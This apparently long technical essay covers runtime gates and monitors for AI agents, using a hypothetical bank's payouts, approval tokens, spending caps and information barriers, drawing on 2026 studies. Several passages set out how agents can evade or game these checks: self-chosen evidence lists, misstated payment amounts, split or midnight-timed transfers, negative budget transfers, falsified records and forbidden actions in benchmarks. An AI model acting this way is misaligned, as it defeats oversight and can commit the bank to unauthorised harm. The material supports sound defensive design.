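A coverage check is meant to prevent decisions that ignore relevant evidence. It tests whether |C ∩ R| / |R| ≥ θ, where R is the set of required items, C is the set of items the agent consulted, and θ is the threshold. Only required items count, so opening a brochure does not make up for a missing bank statement. The gate needs the bank's list of required items and the document store's log of files delivered to the agent.

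Whoever sets the denominator, the list of required documents, has a lot of control over the coverage ratio. An agent that chooses its own list can require three documents, read all three and score 100%. Schrock therefore requires the list to come from the organisation's configuration and never from the party presenting the evidence. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem inside the organisation by specifying a basic policy whose evidence requirements day-to-day policies can add to but cannot remove or weaken. At the bank, the lending department could ask for an extra payslip but could not drop the identity check.

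An item that nobody put on the list cannot lower the coverage ratio. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found the same problem in a gate for coding agents. He had tuned the gate until it let through none of the 87 violations in his own test set. He then had another company's model write new cases without seeing the gate, and the gate let through 35 of 79 violations. After he set aside those that were faults in the test or outside the gate's intended scope, it still missed 16 of the remaining 62. The rule for combining the detectors' outputs made no difference because no detector covered those violations.

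A threshold below 100% also treats the required items as interchangeable. With twenty documents and a threshold of 0.95, the agent may skip any one, including the one that shows a county court judgment for debt. Zabolotnii proves a related result for scores that add up weighted warning signs and block an action when the total reaches a threshold. Any single warning sign is enough to block the action only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a higher threshold, good results elsewhere can outweigh a serious fault. The bank can avoid this by requiring each critical document and applying the ratio only to the rest.

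How much a missing document matters also depends on why it is missing. If the agent skipped one of twenty documents at random, the chance that it skipped the decisive one would be 5%. But an applicant may leave out the statement for the account with the gambling losses, and a lender in a dispute with her may be slow to send its records. An agent that gives up on files it cannot open will tend to miss scans and handwritten letters. In such cases the missing document is more likely than the others to be the one that matters, so an agent with 95% coverage can still miss most of the risk.

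Agents do not always stop when evidence is missing. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents built on six models 27 office tasks that involved a restricted action. The agents took the action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that it was not permitted, and in 10.3% when the researchers had removed the deciding record, so that the agents could not verify permission.

Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions that agents took without the deciding record. These tasks required either a complete running count or the consent of each person concerned. In the worst, which depended on how much data had already been sent abroad, agents went ahead in 26 of 36 runs without the record and in 2 of 18 with it. A total with missing entries can only be too low, so it may appear to be within the limit. This is a plausible explanation, but the study did not establish how the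 models interpreted the gap. It also picked out the four tasks after the results were known. Across the other tasks, the difference between runs with and without the record was small and may be zero.

Full coverage does not show that the agent understood what it read. The document store's log shows that the store delivered a file, but the agent may have ignored part of it. Zhao and Lin also examined 30 harmful runs in which the request had reminded the agent to make the relevant check. In 21 of them, the agent went ahead although the evidence was available. Language models labelled the runs and no person checked the labels, so the figure is only a rough guide.

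In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an underwriting agent receives three separate exceptions to an insurer's guidelines and summarises them as one material issue. The agent's coverage ratio is perfect, but its summary conflicts with the facts. Their controller can detect the conflict because it stores the three exceptions as facts and the summary as the agent's assertion. It cannot determine whether a summary that fits all the facts is a sound judgement.

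### What an approval token covers

An approval token passes if all of these conditions hold:

1. The signature on the token is valid.
2. The action and its parameters match those in the token.
3. The approver has authority over this action.
4. The token has not expired.
5. Nobody has used the token before.

The approval system confirms the signature, the approver, the expiry time and the approved action. A staff register confirms the approver's authority, and the gate keeps its own list of used tokens. The harm is that the agent commits the bank to something nobody with authority agreed to. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists a simpler version of this check among the specifications already common in agent research, in which a confirmation token must equal the one the system issued and no agent may use it twice.

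For the second condition, the bank has to decide which parameters are material. Schrock calls a field "material" if changing it can alter the consequence. For a payment, the material fields include the amount, the currency and the destination. If the bank left the destination off its list, the agent could use a valid token to send an approved £12,000 to the wrong account. The gate must also work out the values of these fields from the request it is about to carry out. If it relied on the agent's description, the agent could describe a payment of £12,000 and submit one of £12,400.

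Requiring an exact match also blocks some harmless changes. The gate would block a payout of £11,900 under the £12,000 token, even though the officer would probably not object. The bank could issue tokens for "up to £12,000", which are just as easy to check, but it would then have to decide whether an officer who approves a maximum has approved every smaller amount.

The third condition concerns the approver's authority over the specific case, which is separate from permission to use the software. In the underwriting example, a junior employee can click "approve" for a building insured at $8.2 million, but company rules require a senior colleague to approve that amount. The gate needs to look up the employee's authority for this case, because a successful login proves only who she is.

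If two copies of an agent present the same single-use token at the same moment, a gate that first reads the list of used tokens and updates it later could accept both. As with the earlier gap between check and use, the remedy is for the gate to check the token and mark it as used in one step. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports 100 trials of a small implementation, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one token. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. The test ran in the memory of a single program, so it does not show that a bank with servers in several cities would get the same result.

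The gate should mark the token as used before it sends the payment. If the connection then fails, the bank may not know whether the money went out, so Schrock forbids a retry until the payment system has confirmed what happened.

In the example payout, the agent now has to fetch a new credit report and get approval for £12,400. It should fetch the report first, because in Zabolotnii's design an approval lapses if the information behind it changes before the action. If the officer approves before the new report arrives, she has to approve again. Otherwise her approval stands, even if she goes home before the payment is made.

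### Whether the approver understood

A valid token shows that someone with the right authority approved the payment, but not that she read the request or could have judged it. Most published figures on this come from software development, where coding agents ask for permission many times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, the company replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

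Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file would do them no harm, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. A loan officer who is accountable for her decisions might do better. Still, the testers faced the same low stakes throughout, so the decline within sessions suggests that repeated requests wear down attention.

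Records of real work also suggest this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The agents' code could still have improved in ways the study did not measure.

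A long delay before an approval is weak evidence that the officer thought about it, which limits how well a bank can detect careless approvals by recording how long officers take. In the same study, the time before a review was finished grew to about three and a half times its earlier length while comments declined. The study attributes this to requests waiting longer in a queue and getting less active inspection.

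People who are careful about one kind of check may not be careful about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. The sample was not representative, and the survey does not show why these developers did it more often. Perhaps the people who use agents most both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

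Attention would not help users much if the approval request left out what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had turned the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so it is poor evidence of growing trust.

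Better requests may help. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of this difference must come from the content, since a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command to list files. Still, the rejected plans show that the same users do not approve everything. The bank could ask its officer fewer questions and show her the amount, the recipient and whatever has changed since the last approval. The gate can then check that she received this information, but not that she considered it.

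### Four exact checks on a customer-service agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how much exact checks help an agent that changes and cancels customers' bookings at a simulated airline. The agent is told to follow the airline's written policy, but its tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message, so neither the agent nor an operator would have noticed.

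The team added four gates, each a short program that reads the database before a change and applies one rule. One blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken do not allow it. Another checks baggage allowances, and a third blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session, which amounts to a coverage check with one required item.

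With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the agent completed 29.6% of 250 attempts correctly without the gates and 42.0% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with 750 new attempts in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of the tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them.

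The gates differed greatly in quality. The team compared each blocked change with the benchmark's correct solution, pooling the results of several runs:

| Gate | Changes blocked | Correctly blocked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before change | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate is deterministic, but it was nearly always wrong. An exact check shows whether a condition holds, but someone still has to translate the written policy into the right condition. The cancellation gate produced almost all of the benefit and was the only gate whose removal lowered the agent's success rate.

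A block also leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In one task, the agent kept trying a forbidden change that the gate blocked, and it failed all five attempts without finding a permitted alternative. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes, extra gates brought no benefit. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which may be due to chance, and much of the drop came from a programming error in the gates.

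With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team ran this test only once and the true gain could be close to zero. Newer models may need such gates less often. In Zhao and Lin's benchmark, agents built on GPT-6 Astra avoided prohibited actions in 99.1% of the runs that tested for them, but failed to complete 15.8% of the legitimate tasks. The lowest-scoring of the twelve models avoided prohibited actions in only 62.7% of runs that tested for them.

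The main weakness of the airline experiment is that Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write the gates and to test them. They also did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked equally well. Because each refusal came with a reason, the agent may have benefited from the explanation as well as the block.

### Why the facts should come from someone else

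In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, but in at most one of 16 without them. Even an honest agent could fail by believing the customer. The gate used facts from the database instead of the conversation.

If an agent writes its own record, all three checks can get the arithmetic right and still produce a worthless result. The agent could enter today's date for an old credit report, list a document it never opened, or report an approval that nobody gave. It might do so because it is mistaken, has been deceived by someone, or is pursuing some other aim.

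Salfeld-Nebgen defends independent attestation by comparing agents with doctors, judges and financial officers. Before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, institutions require evidence from separate authorities rather than trying to monitor her reasoning. He argues that correctness often depends on facts outside the agent's software. For example, a prescription can name a real drug and a plausible dose but still be wrong because the prescriber's licence lapsed last week, which inspecting the request would not reveal.

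The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a doctor who misleads a pharmacist can lose her licence or go to prison. That threat deters many frauds that the paperwork would miss. An agent has no comparable reason to be careful, so a check on an agent has to rely more on the evidence.

Some facts, such as whether the applicant can afford the repayments, come from a calculation instead of an outside source. For these, Salfeld-Nebgen would let the agent run a bank-approved program and submit a cryptographic proof that it ran the program unaltered. The proof covers only the calculation, so the income figure that goes into it still needs its own source.

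Attestation moves trust from the agent to the sources, which can also fail. Someone may steal a source's signing key. A program that extracts the amount from a scanned estimate may misread $7,200 as $1,200, and the gate will then reach the same wrong decision every time it runs. Using several sources protects against such errors only if the sources are independent. If the bank's income check and its affordability check read the same database, one bad entry will corrupt both.

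Collecting signatures from several outside services also takes time and engineering work. Salfeld-Nebgen considers this worthwhile for high-stakes actions but possibly excessive for routine ones. The bank might require a full set of attestations before paying out a loan, but none before sending a customer her own statement.

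## Rules about sequences of actions

The checks on the £12,400 payout each compared one payment with its evidence, but other rules depend on what the agent has already done. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a policy system for agents, an agent has to send a refund but learns the right recipient and amount only when it reads the transaction history. Nobody can write those values into a rule beforehand, but a rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if its recipient and amount match a sender and an amount from the past week.

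A gate can check this rule exactly if it has kept the list, with each sender paired with the right amount. Without the pairing, the agent could send one customer another customer's refund. The rule is also a safety property, since a payment to anyone else breaks it at a definite step. A rule that depends on history can therefore be checked exactly, as long as the gate records the history the rule needs. Some conditions still can't be checked exactly with such a record, and *Sapien* gives the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

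### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. They call the steps an agent has completed so far its partial path, and each step has a type, an input and an output. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is its partial path, s* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is the state that the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. For most policies it is simply 0 or 1.

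Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If an agent may read the customer database and send email, access control allows both actions in either order. Kaptein and colleagues point out that these two permissions are enough to leak the data.

Their rule for this case gives every data source a sensitivity level. Suppose the bank uses levels from 0 to 4 and puts its customer database at 3. The score of an external email is the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the highest possible level. An external email therefore scores 0 before the agent reads anything sensitive and 3/4, or 0.75, after it reads the database. Reading a public web page afterwards does not lower the score. An email to a colleague always scores 0. The bank decides at which score the gate should ask a person and at which it should block the email.

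The same inputs always produce the same score, but a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such emails leak customer data. A new year's greeting to a supplier would get the same score as an email with the whole database attached. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the software from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, treats scores as measures of seriousness rather than probabilities, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to calibrate them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. A bank would probably lose little by using a yes-or-no rule instead, such as "no external email after reading data at level 3 or above, unless a person approves it".

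Instead of rereading the whole path before every action, the gate can keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. It updates these values after each step, so a check takes no longer at step 5,000 than at step 5. These values contain all the information about the path needed to check the paper's example policies.

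How much the gate must remember depends on the rules. If the rules require different answers to the same request after two different histories, the gate's memory must differ between those histories. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a version of this, showing that any decision-maker can always choose a valid action exactly when all the situations it cannot tell apart have a valid action in common. A gate can usually meet this condition by blocking, but if its memory doesn't distinguish enough histories, it will also block agents that have done nothing wrong.

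### A running total

Suppose the bank limits each transfer to £2,500, and the total to any one recipient to £10,000 a day. An agent proposes five transfers of £2,400 to the same recipient. Each is under the limit for a single transfer, so a gate without memory would allow them all. A gate with a running total allows a transfer only if the total so far plus the new amount is at most £10,000:

| Transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Result |
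|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £2,400 | Allowed |
| 2 | £2,400 | £4,800 | Allowed |
| 3 | £4,800 | £7,200 | Allowed |
| 4 | £7,200 | £9,600 | Allowed |
| 5 | £9,600 | £12,000 | Blocked |

To enforce a daily cap on the amount sent to each recipient, the gate only has to store the total sent to that recipient so far that day. The order of the transfers doesn't matter. A count of them would not be enough, because the gate has to refuse another £500 after four transfers of £2,400 but can allow it after four of £2,300. Ray uses a cap of this kind as a running example and takes the day from a trusted clock.

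Suppose the agent sends three of the five transfers to one recipient and two to another. The totals are £7,200 and £4,800, so the whole £12,000 goes out. With four transfers to each, it could send £19,200. The gate correctly allows these transfers because the cap applies to each recipient separately. The agent may be paying two unrelated bills or splitting one payment to stay under the cap, and the totals are the same in both cases.

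The bank could group payments differently when it adds them up. A limit on the total from each paying account would catch the split, but it would also stop a customer from paying a builder and a car dealer on the same day. A limit on the agent's overall total would stop the lending agent after a few payouts, whoever the borrowers were. A limit on the total to each recipient account's legal owner would catch someone who uses two accounts, if the bank has a reliable record of who owns them, but not two friends who share the money afterwards. The bank can use several of these limits at once, though each will also block some legitimate payments.

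The period the total covers also matters. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send one recipient four transfers at 23:55 and four more at 00:05. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) instead uses a budget over the previous 24 hours. This counts all eight transfers together, but the gate has to store the time and amount of each transfer so that it can remove old ones from the total.

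Rules that keep a running total also need to handle negative amounts correctly. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), software for running agents, accepted negative amounts when one agent handed part of its budget to another, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative sum. Similarly, a transfer of −£2,400 would reduce the bank's running total if the gate accepted it.

Running totals are also useful for more than money. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The paper's monitor counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change something, and the amount of text the agent processes. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs of similar tasks, so about one in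 twenty of those runs would have exceeded that limit.

An agent that reaches one of these limits has to reconsider its action. The monitor then raises the limit by half, so an agent that keeps trying can get further each time. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the other three it was at most 1.4%. These figures are for the whole system, which also restricts tools and recipients, so they do not measure the effect of the running totals alone.

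### Checking whether a rule can ever be violated

Rule writers also want to know whether a rule can ever take effect. Suppose the bank blocks payouts from any account with the status "frozen", but the fraud system writes "suspended" instead. The rule never blocks anything, and no error message appears. A checking program could find the mistake before the rule goes live by searching for a sequence of actions that violates the rule. If none exists, somebody has probably made an error.

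Ray's Theorem 6 shows that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule set in that language whether it can be violated. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule set that carries out one instruction of the imitated program each time the agent acts, and that the agent violates if the program stops. Determining whether these rules can be violated therefore requires determining whether the program stops, which is the halting problem. A gate can still enforce the rules, because it only has to check the actions the agent proposes.

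Theorem 7 concerns a more restricted language, in which counters can only increase. A rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter, and an action that names one recipient can change only that recipient's counters. The language also allows a fixed set of counters for overall quotas. For these rules, a program can always determine whether a violation is possible. It may take a very long time, but it needs only polynomial space, which means its memory use grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the rules.

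The £10,000 cap shows why this works. A recipient's total cannot fall, so once it passes £10,000 it stays above the cap, and the program can treat all higher totals as one case. In whole pounds, that leaves 10,002 cases: each total from £0 to £10,000, and anything higher. The program needs to examine only one recipient, because the same rule applies to all of them and none affects another's total.

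The rule writer therefore has to start a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one, and give refunds their own counter instead of subtracting them from payments. A rule that refunds may not exceed payments is outside the restricted language because it compares two counters. Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the full difficulty even if both counters only rise, since the difference between them can fall. A total over the previous 24 hours is also outside the language, because it falls as old transfers drop out.

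The bank may still have good reasons to use such rules. Many rule sets are easy to check, and Theorem 6 assumes that counters have no upper limit. If every counter has a fixed maximum, a program can in principle search all the states, although there may be too many to search in practice.

A rule can also pass the check and still be a poor one. The cap per recipient passes because five transfers violate it, but the agent can get around it by splitting the money between two recipients.

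### Information barriers

A bank that advises companies on mergers must not share what it learns with its own traders. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) describes a scenario in which one agent is allowed to read a confidential deal room and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the deal room reaches the traders, and a log that lists the reading and the message does not show whether the message used that information.

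Whether a gate can check this depends on how the bank defines the barrier. If the bank requires noninterference, someone has to compare the actual run with one in which the first agent never read the deal room. If the bank instead forbids any message containing data derived from the deal room, the gate can check the rule using a single run, as long as the record shows where each piece of data came from.

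Kaptein and colleagues use a simpler rule that labels agents instead of data. Once an agent has read material from one side of the barrier, the gate blocks it from any action that involves the other side, including sending harmless messages. As stated, the rule covers only the agent that did the reading, so if that agent gives a summary to a second agent, the label has to go with the summary. Kaptein and colleagues leave open what agents should pass on when they delegate work, but they think it should include at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels.

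*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a gate that labels the whole session with one of four levels, from public to restricted. The level can only rise, so an agent that opens one restricted file stays under the strictest rules until the session ends.

Chen and colleagues' gate tracks individual values, such as a salary or a phone number, so it can let unrelated messages through. But it must recognise a value when it reappears, and many of its errors in the team's own tests came from missing disguised values or mistaking harmless ones for protected data. A message like "I'd buy some of this company before Thursday" could reveal a merger without repeating any value from the deal room.

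### Several gates on one action

Separate monitors can together enforce all their rules if they only block actions. If one monitor can also alter an action, another monitor's earlier decision may not apply to the altered version.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated purchasing agent whose three gates check its authority, its budget and the quality of its data. If the data gate finds an outdated price, it substitutes a stored one, which changes the order's value. In one case the authority gate approved an order worth 31.06 because it was under the cap of 35.54. The corrected price raised the order's value to 40.02, above the cap, but a system that ran each gate only once would still have placed the order.

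Besanson proposes recalculating everything after a correction and then running all the gates again on the final order. In 30 simulated runs, no order placed under this procedure violated any gate. In one run of 10,164 decisions, running the gates only once let through 239 orders that broke a limit. Besanson had set the caps between the old and new values, so the result does not show how common the problem is in real companies. The guarantee depends on nothing else changing between the final check and the order.

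The result can also depend on which correction comes first. Suppose the agent orders 10 items on a budget of 100, using an outdated price of 8 instead of the correct price of 12. If the data gate runs first, it raises the cost to 120, and the budget gate then cuts the order to 8 items, which cost 96. If the budget gate runs first, the order passes at an apparent cost of 80, and the data gate then raises the cost to 120. A final round of checks would block that order, although a smaller one would have fit the budget. Besanson tested 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and the two sequences gave different results in 86 of them. With three or more gates that make corrections, one correction may trigger another, and Besanson offers no general proof that the process ends.

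A gate's memory can also store errors. The data gate treats the last price it accepted as reliable, so a wrong but plausible price can then replace later ones. This happened about 15 times per run in the daily ordering simulation. When the gate required three consistent prices before treating one as reliable, the average fell to 0.2. The same could happen to any gate that learns what is normal from actions it previously allowed.

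Gates that return scores can interfere with each other even if none of them changes the action. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies as 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), which is the probability of at least one violation if the violations are independent. Ten scores of 0.1 combine to about 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. If all ten policies are reacting to the same database read, they are not independent, and the formula in effect counts one concern ten times.

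### Actions spread over agents, sessions and accounts

A running total works only if everyone who spends from the budget uses the same record. Peng and Wu describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each propose to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. If the gate checks both transfers before either takes effect, it finds 9 credits spent each time and allows both, so the team spends 11. Because the transfers share no account, a database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts will not detect the overspending.

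Peng and Wu require the result to be the same as if the actions had taken effect one at a time in some order, each checked against the state immediately before it. The bank could achieve this by locking the whole system during every action, but then a payment waiting for an officer's approval would hold up all the others. Peng and Wu's system protects only the records that a particular rule depends on, so unrelated payments can proceed.

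Another option is to reserve money in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets and compares ways for three agents working at the same time to share one budget. In one setup, the budget is 60 units and each agent expects its next call to cost 31. If all three check the balance before any records its spending, they all go ahead, and their expected total is 93. If each agent checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step, the first reservation leaves 29 units, which is too little for either of the others to start.

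Dividing the budget beforehand also prevents overspending and requires less coordination. But if three agents each get 20, none can make its call, even though the whole budget would cover one.

A reservation protects the total only if the payment system never charges more than the reserved amount. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this an explicit condition. If a provider may exceed a limit by some tolerance, the system has to reserve that tolerance as well. The bank should also release a reservation when another gate blocks the transfer, or the recipient's total will include money that was never sent.

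Telling the agents about the shared total may not help much. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. They exceeded the limit in all five runs without a running count, and in four of five runs when they could see one. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, they could not exceed the limit. Five runs of one task are too few to show how often agents exceed a shared limit, but they show that agents can do so even when they can see the correct count.

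The same problem arises between sessions. Du and colleagues' totals cover a single task, as do most of the values stored by Kaptein and colleagues' gate. If the bank kept its daily transfer total this way, an agent could get a new £10,000 allowance by starting a new task, so the bank has to store the total outside any one session. A shared record may also lag behind events. Kyvvu's software allows copies of its record to differ briefly, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that the software may miss violations when many agents act at once.

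A shared record is harder to keep when the accounts are at different organisations. If the agent's owner also has an account at a second bank, each bank can enforce its own £10,000 cap correctly while the same recipient gets nearly £20,000. To apply one cap across both accounts, the banks would have to exchange records and agree on which accounts belong to the same person.

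## Telling checkable rules from rules that need judgement

Before a gate can enforce a spending cap or an information barrier, someone has to decide whether a program can check the rule. Lawyers have long made a similar distinction between rules and standards. Suppose a regulator requires the bank's agent to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. The requirement to disclose within three business days is a rule, and the requirement to disclose "material" conflicts is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, bases the distinction on when a law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what someone did.

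Kaplow mainly compares how much work rules and standards require. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret, for people deciding what to do and whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A gate may apply the same provision thousands of times a day, which spreads the work of writing it over many uses, so the case for rules seems stronger for a gate than for a court.

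The bank could therefore replace "material" with "any holding worth more than £5,000". A gate could check this against a register of holdings, but it would miss a £4,000 stake that makes up most of an employee's savings and catch a £6,000 stake that hardly matters to a millionaire. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. Adding exceptions for both employees would make the bank's rule longer, but it would still be a rule.

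Even "three business days" leaves a programmer with decisions to make, such as when the three days begin and whether the bank has to send the disclosure by the deadline or the customer has to receive it. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, as Robohub reported. All of them had figures for the speed and the limit, yet their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre. So even an exact check requires judgement, but only when someone writes it, and the programmer's colleagues can then review the result.

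### Koch's six criteria

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding which requirements a gate should enforce. Koch, an independent researcher, starts from general standards for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which set goals for an organisation but contain nothing a program could run. The examples in the last column are from the hypothetical bank.

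| Criterion | A requirement scores high if | Example that would score low |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Too many loans to one industry, which shows over months |
| Observability | A machine can read all the necessary facts beforehand | Whether the applicant is about to lose her job |
| Determinacy | Someone can write it as a precise rule | "Give due consideration to customers in difficulty" |
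| Judgement load | It needs little social or ethical judgement | Whether a letter to a widow is tactful |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | A wrong label on an internal file |
| Clarity of evidence | The log shows what the control did and who was responsible | A refusal that several agents shaped without separate log entries |

Koch calls the criteria heuristics and gives them no weights. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the criteria measure different things. Timing and reversibility show whether a check before the action is worth having, while observability, determinacy and judgement load show whether one is possible. For example, a ban on manipulative letters may be urgent because a letter can't be unsent, but that doesn't make the ban easier to check.

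In Koch's worked example, a company uses an agent to compare suppliers' quotes and draft purchase orders. One of its five requirements is that only approved vendors may receive orders. Koch rewrites this as seven items: who acts, the kind of action, the resource it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the person or department accountable. The agent may create an order only if the vendor is on the approved list. The gate allows or denies the order and keeps a signed record, and the procurement department is accountable. The requirement scores high because the rule is precise and the company has the list before the order goes out.

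A rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 also scores high. Koch rates two other rules slightly lower. One limits the agent to the systems it needs, which the company can mostly enforce beforehand by restricting the agent's credentials. The other requires that people can attribute and replay every change the agent makes. The gate can log the changes, but people replay and review them later.

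The fifth requirement, that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable", scores low because it is too open-ended to check before the agent acts. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. A gate could still check parts of it, for example that every ranking comes with an explanation and that rejected suppliers receive an address for complaints. These checks would show that an explanation exists, but not that it is accurate or that the ranking is fair.

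Someone still has to judge whether a rule is "determinate", and Koch did not test whether two people using the criteria would give the same scores.

### Sorting rules by hand

Before sorting agents' rules in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. They found that 49 benchmarks stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour, and 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven contained verifiable rules.

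The team then went through the policies of a customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records agent. After setting aside sentences that were not requirements for the agent, they judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket is the ticket holder.

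The 74% is probably a poor guide to company policies in general. The customer-service and car policies came from the few benchmarks with verifiable rules. The medical benchmark had no such policy, so the team had language models write one. The team had hoped to work out policies for other benchmarks from their answer keys, but the keys were often inconsistent. No single rule fits the key for one sales-software benchmark, where an agent should refuse to say whether a lead is qualified "considering recent discussions" but should answer almost the same question when it begins "after assessing recent discussions".

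The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a procedure, and words that take common sense to interpret. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate could check this, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Whether a rule counts as checkable therefore depends partly on which substitutes its owner will accept.

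### Asking models to sort them

Sorting by hand takes time, so a bank may want a model to do it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can. The study covers 832 predicates from six collections:

| Collection | Predicates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 |
| Guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers | 56 |
| Rules of a working credit agent | 73 |
| Invented policies with known answers | 328 |
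| Two sets of clear cases, one checkable and one not | 200 |

Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled every predicate as either decidable by a fixed procedure or needing judgement. They produced about 22,000 labels across several versions of the instructions and the wording.

A model can mislabel a predicate in two ways: over-claiming is labelling it checkable when it needs judgement, and under-claiming is labelling it as needing judgement when a program could check it. If the bank over-claims "material", it might use a program that passes every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the log would record compliance that nobody had assessed. If it under-claims "within three business days", it pays for a judge to compare two dates. Judges make mistakes too, but the bank can at least see what it spends on unnecessary judging. Over-claiming leaves no such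 sign, and the system never escalates the case because it treats the matter as settled.

Rhodes measures agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each pair of models had a kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA.

The lowest value comes from GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 predicates checkable, and Llama labelled 145. They gave the same label to 123 predicates, or 53.2%. If each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 41.8%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

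(0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) ≈ 0.20

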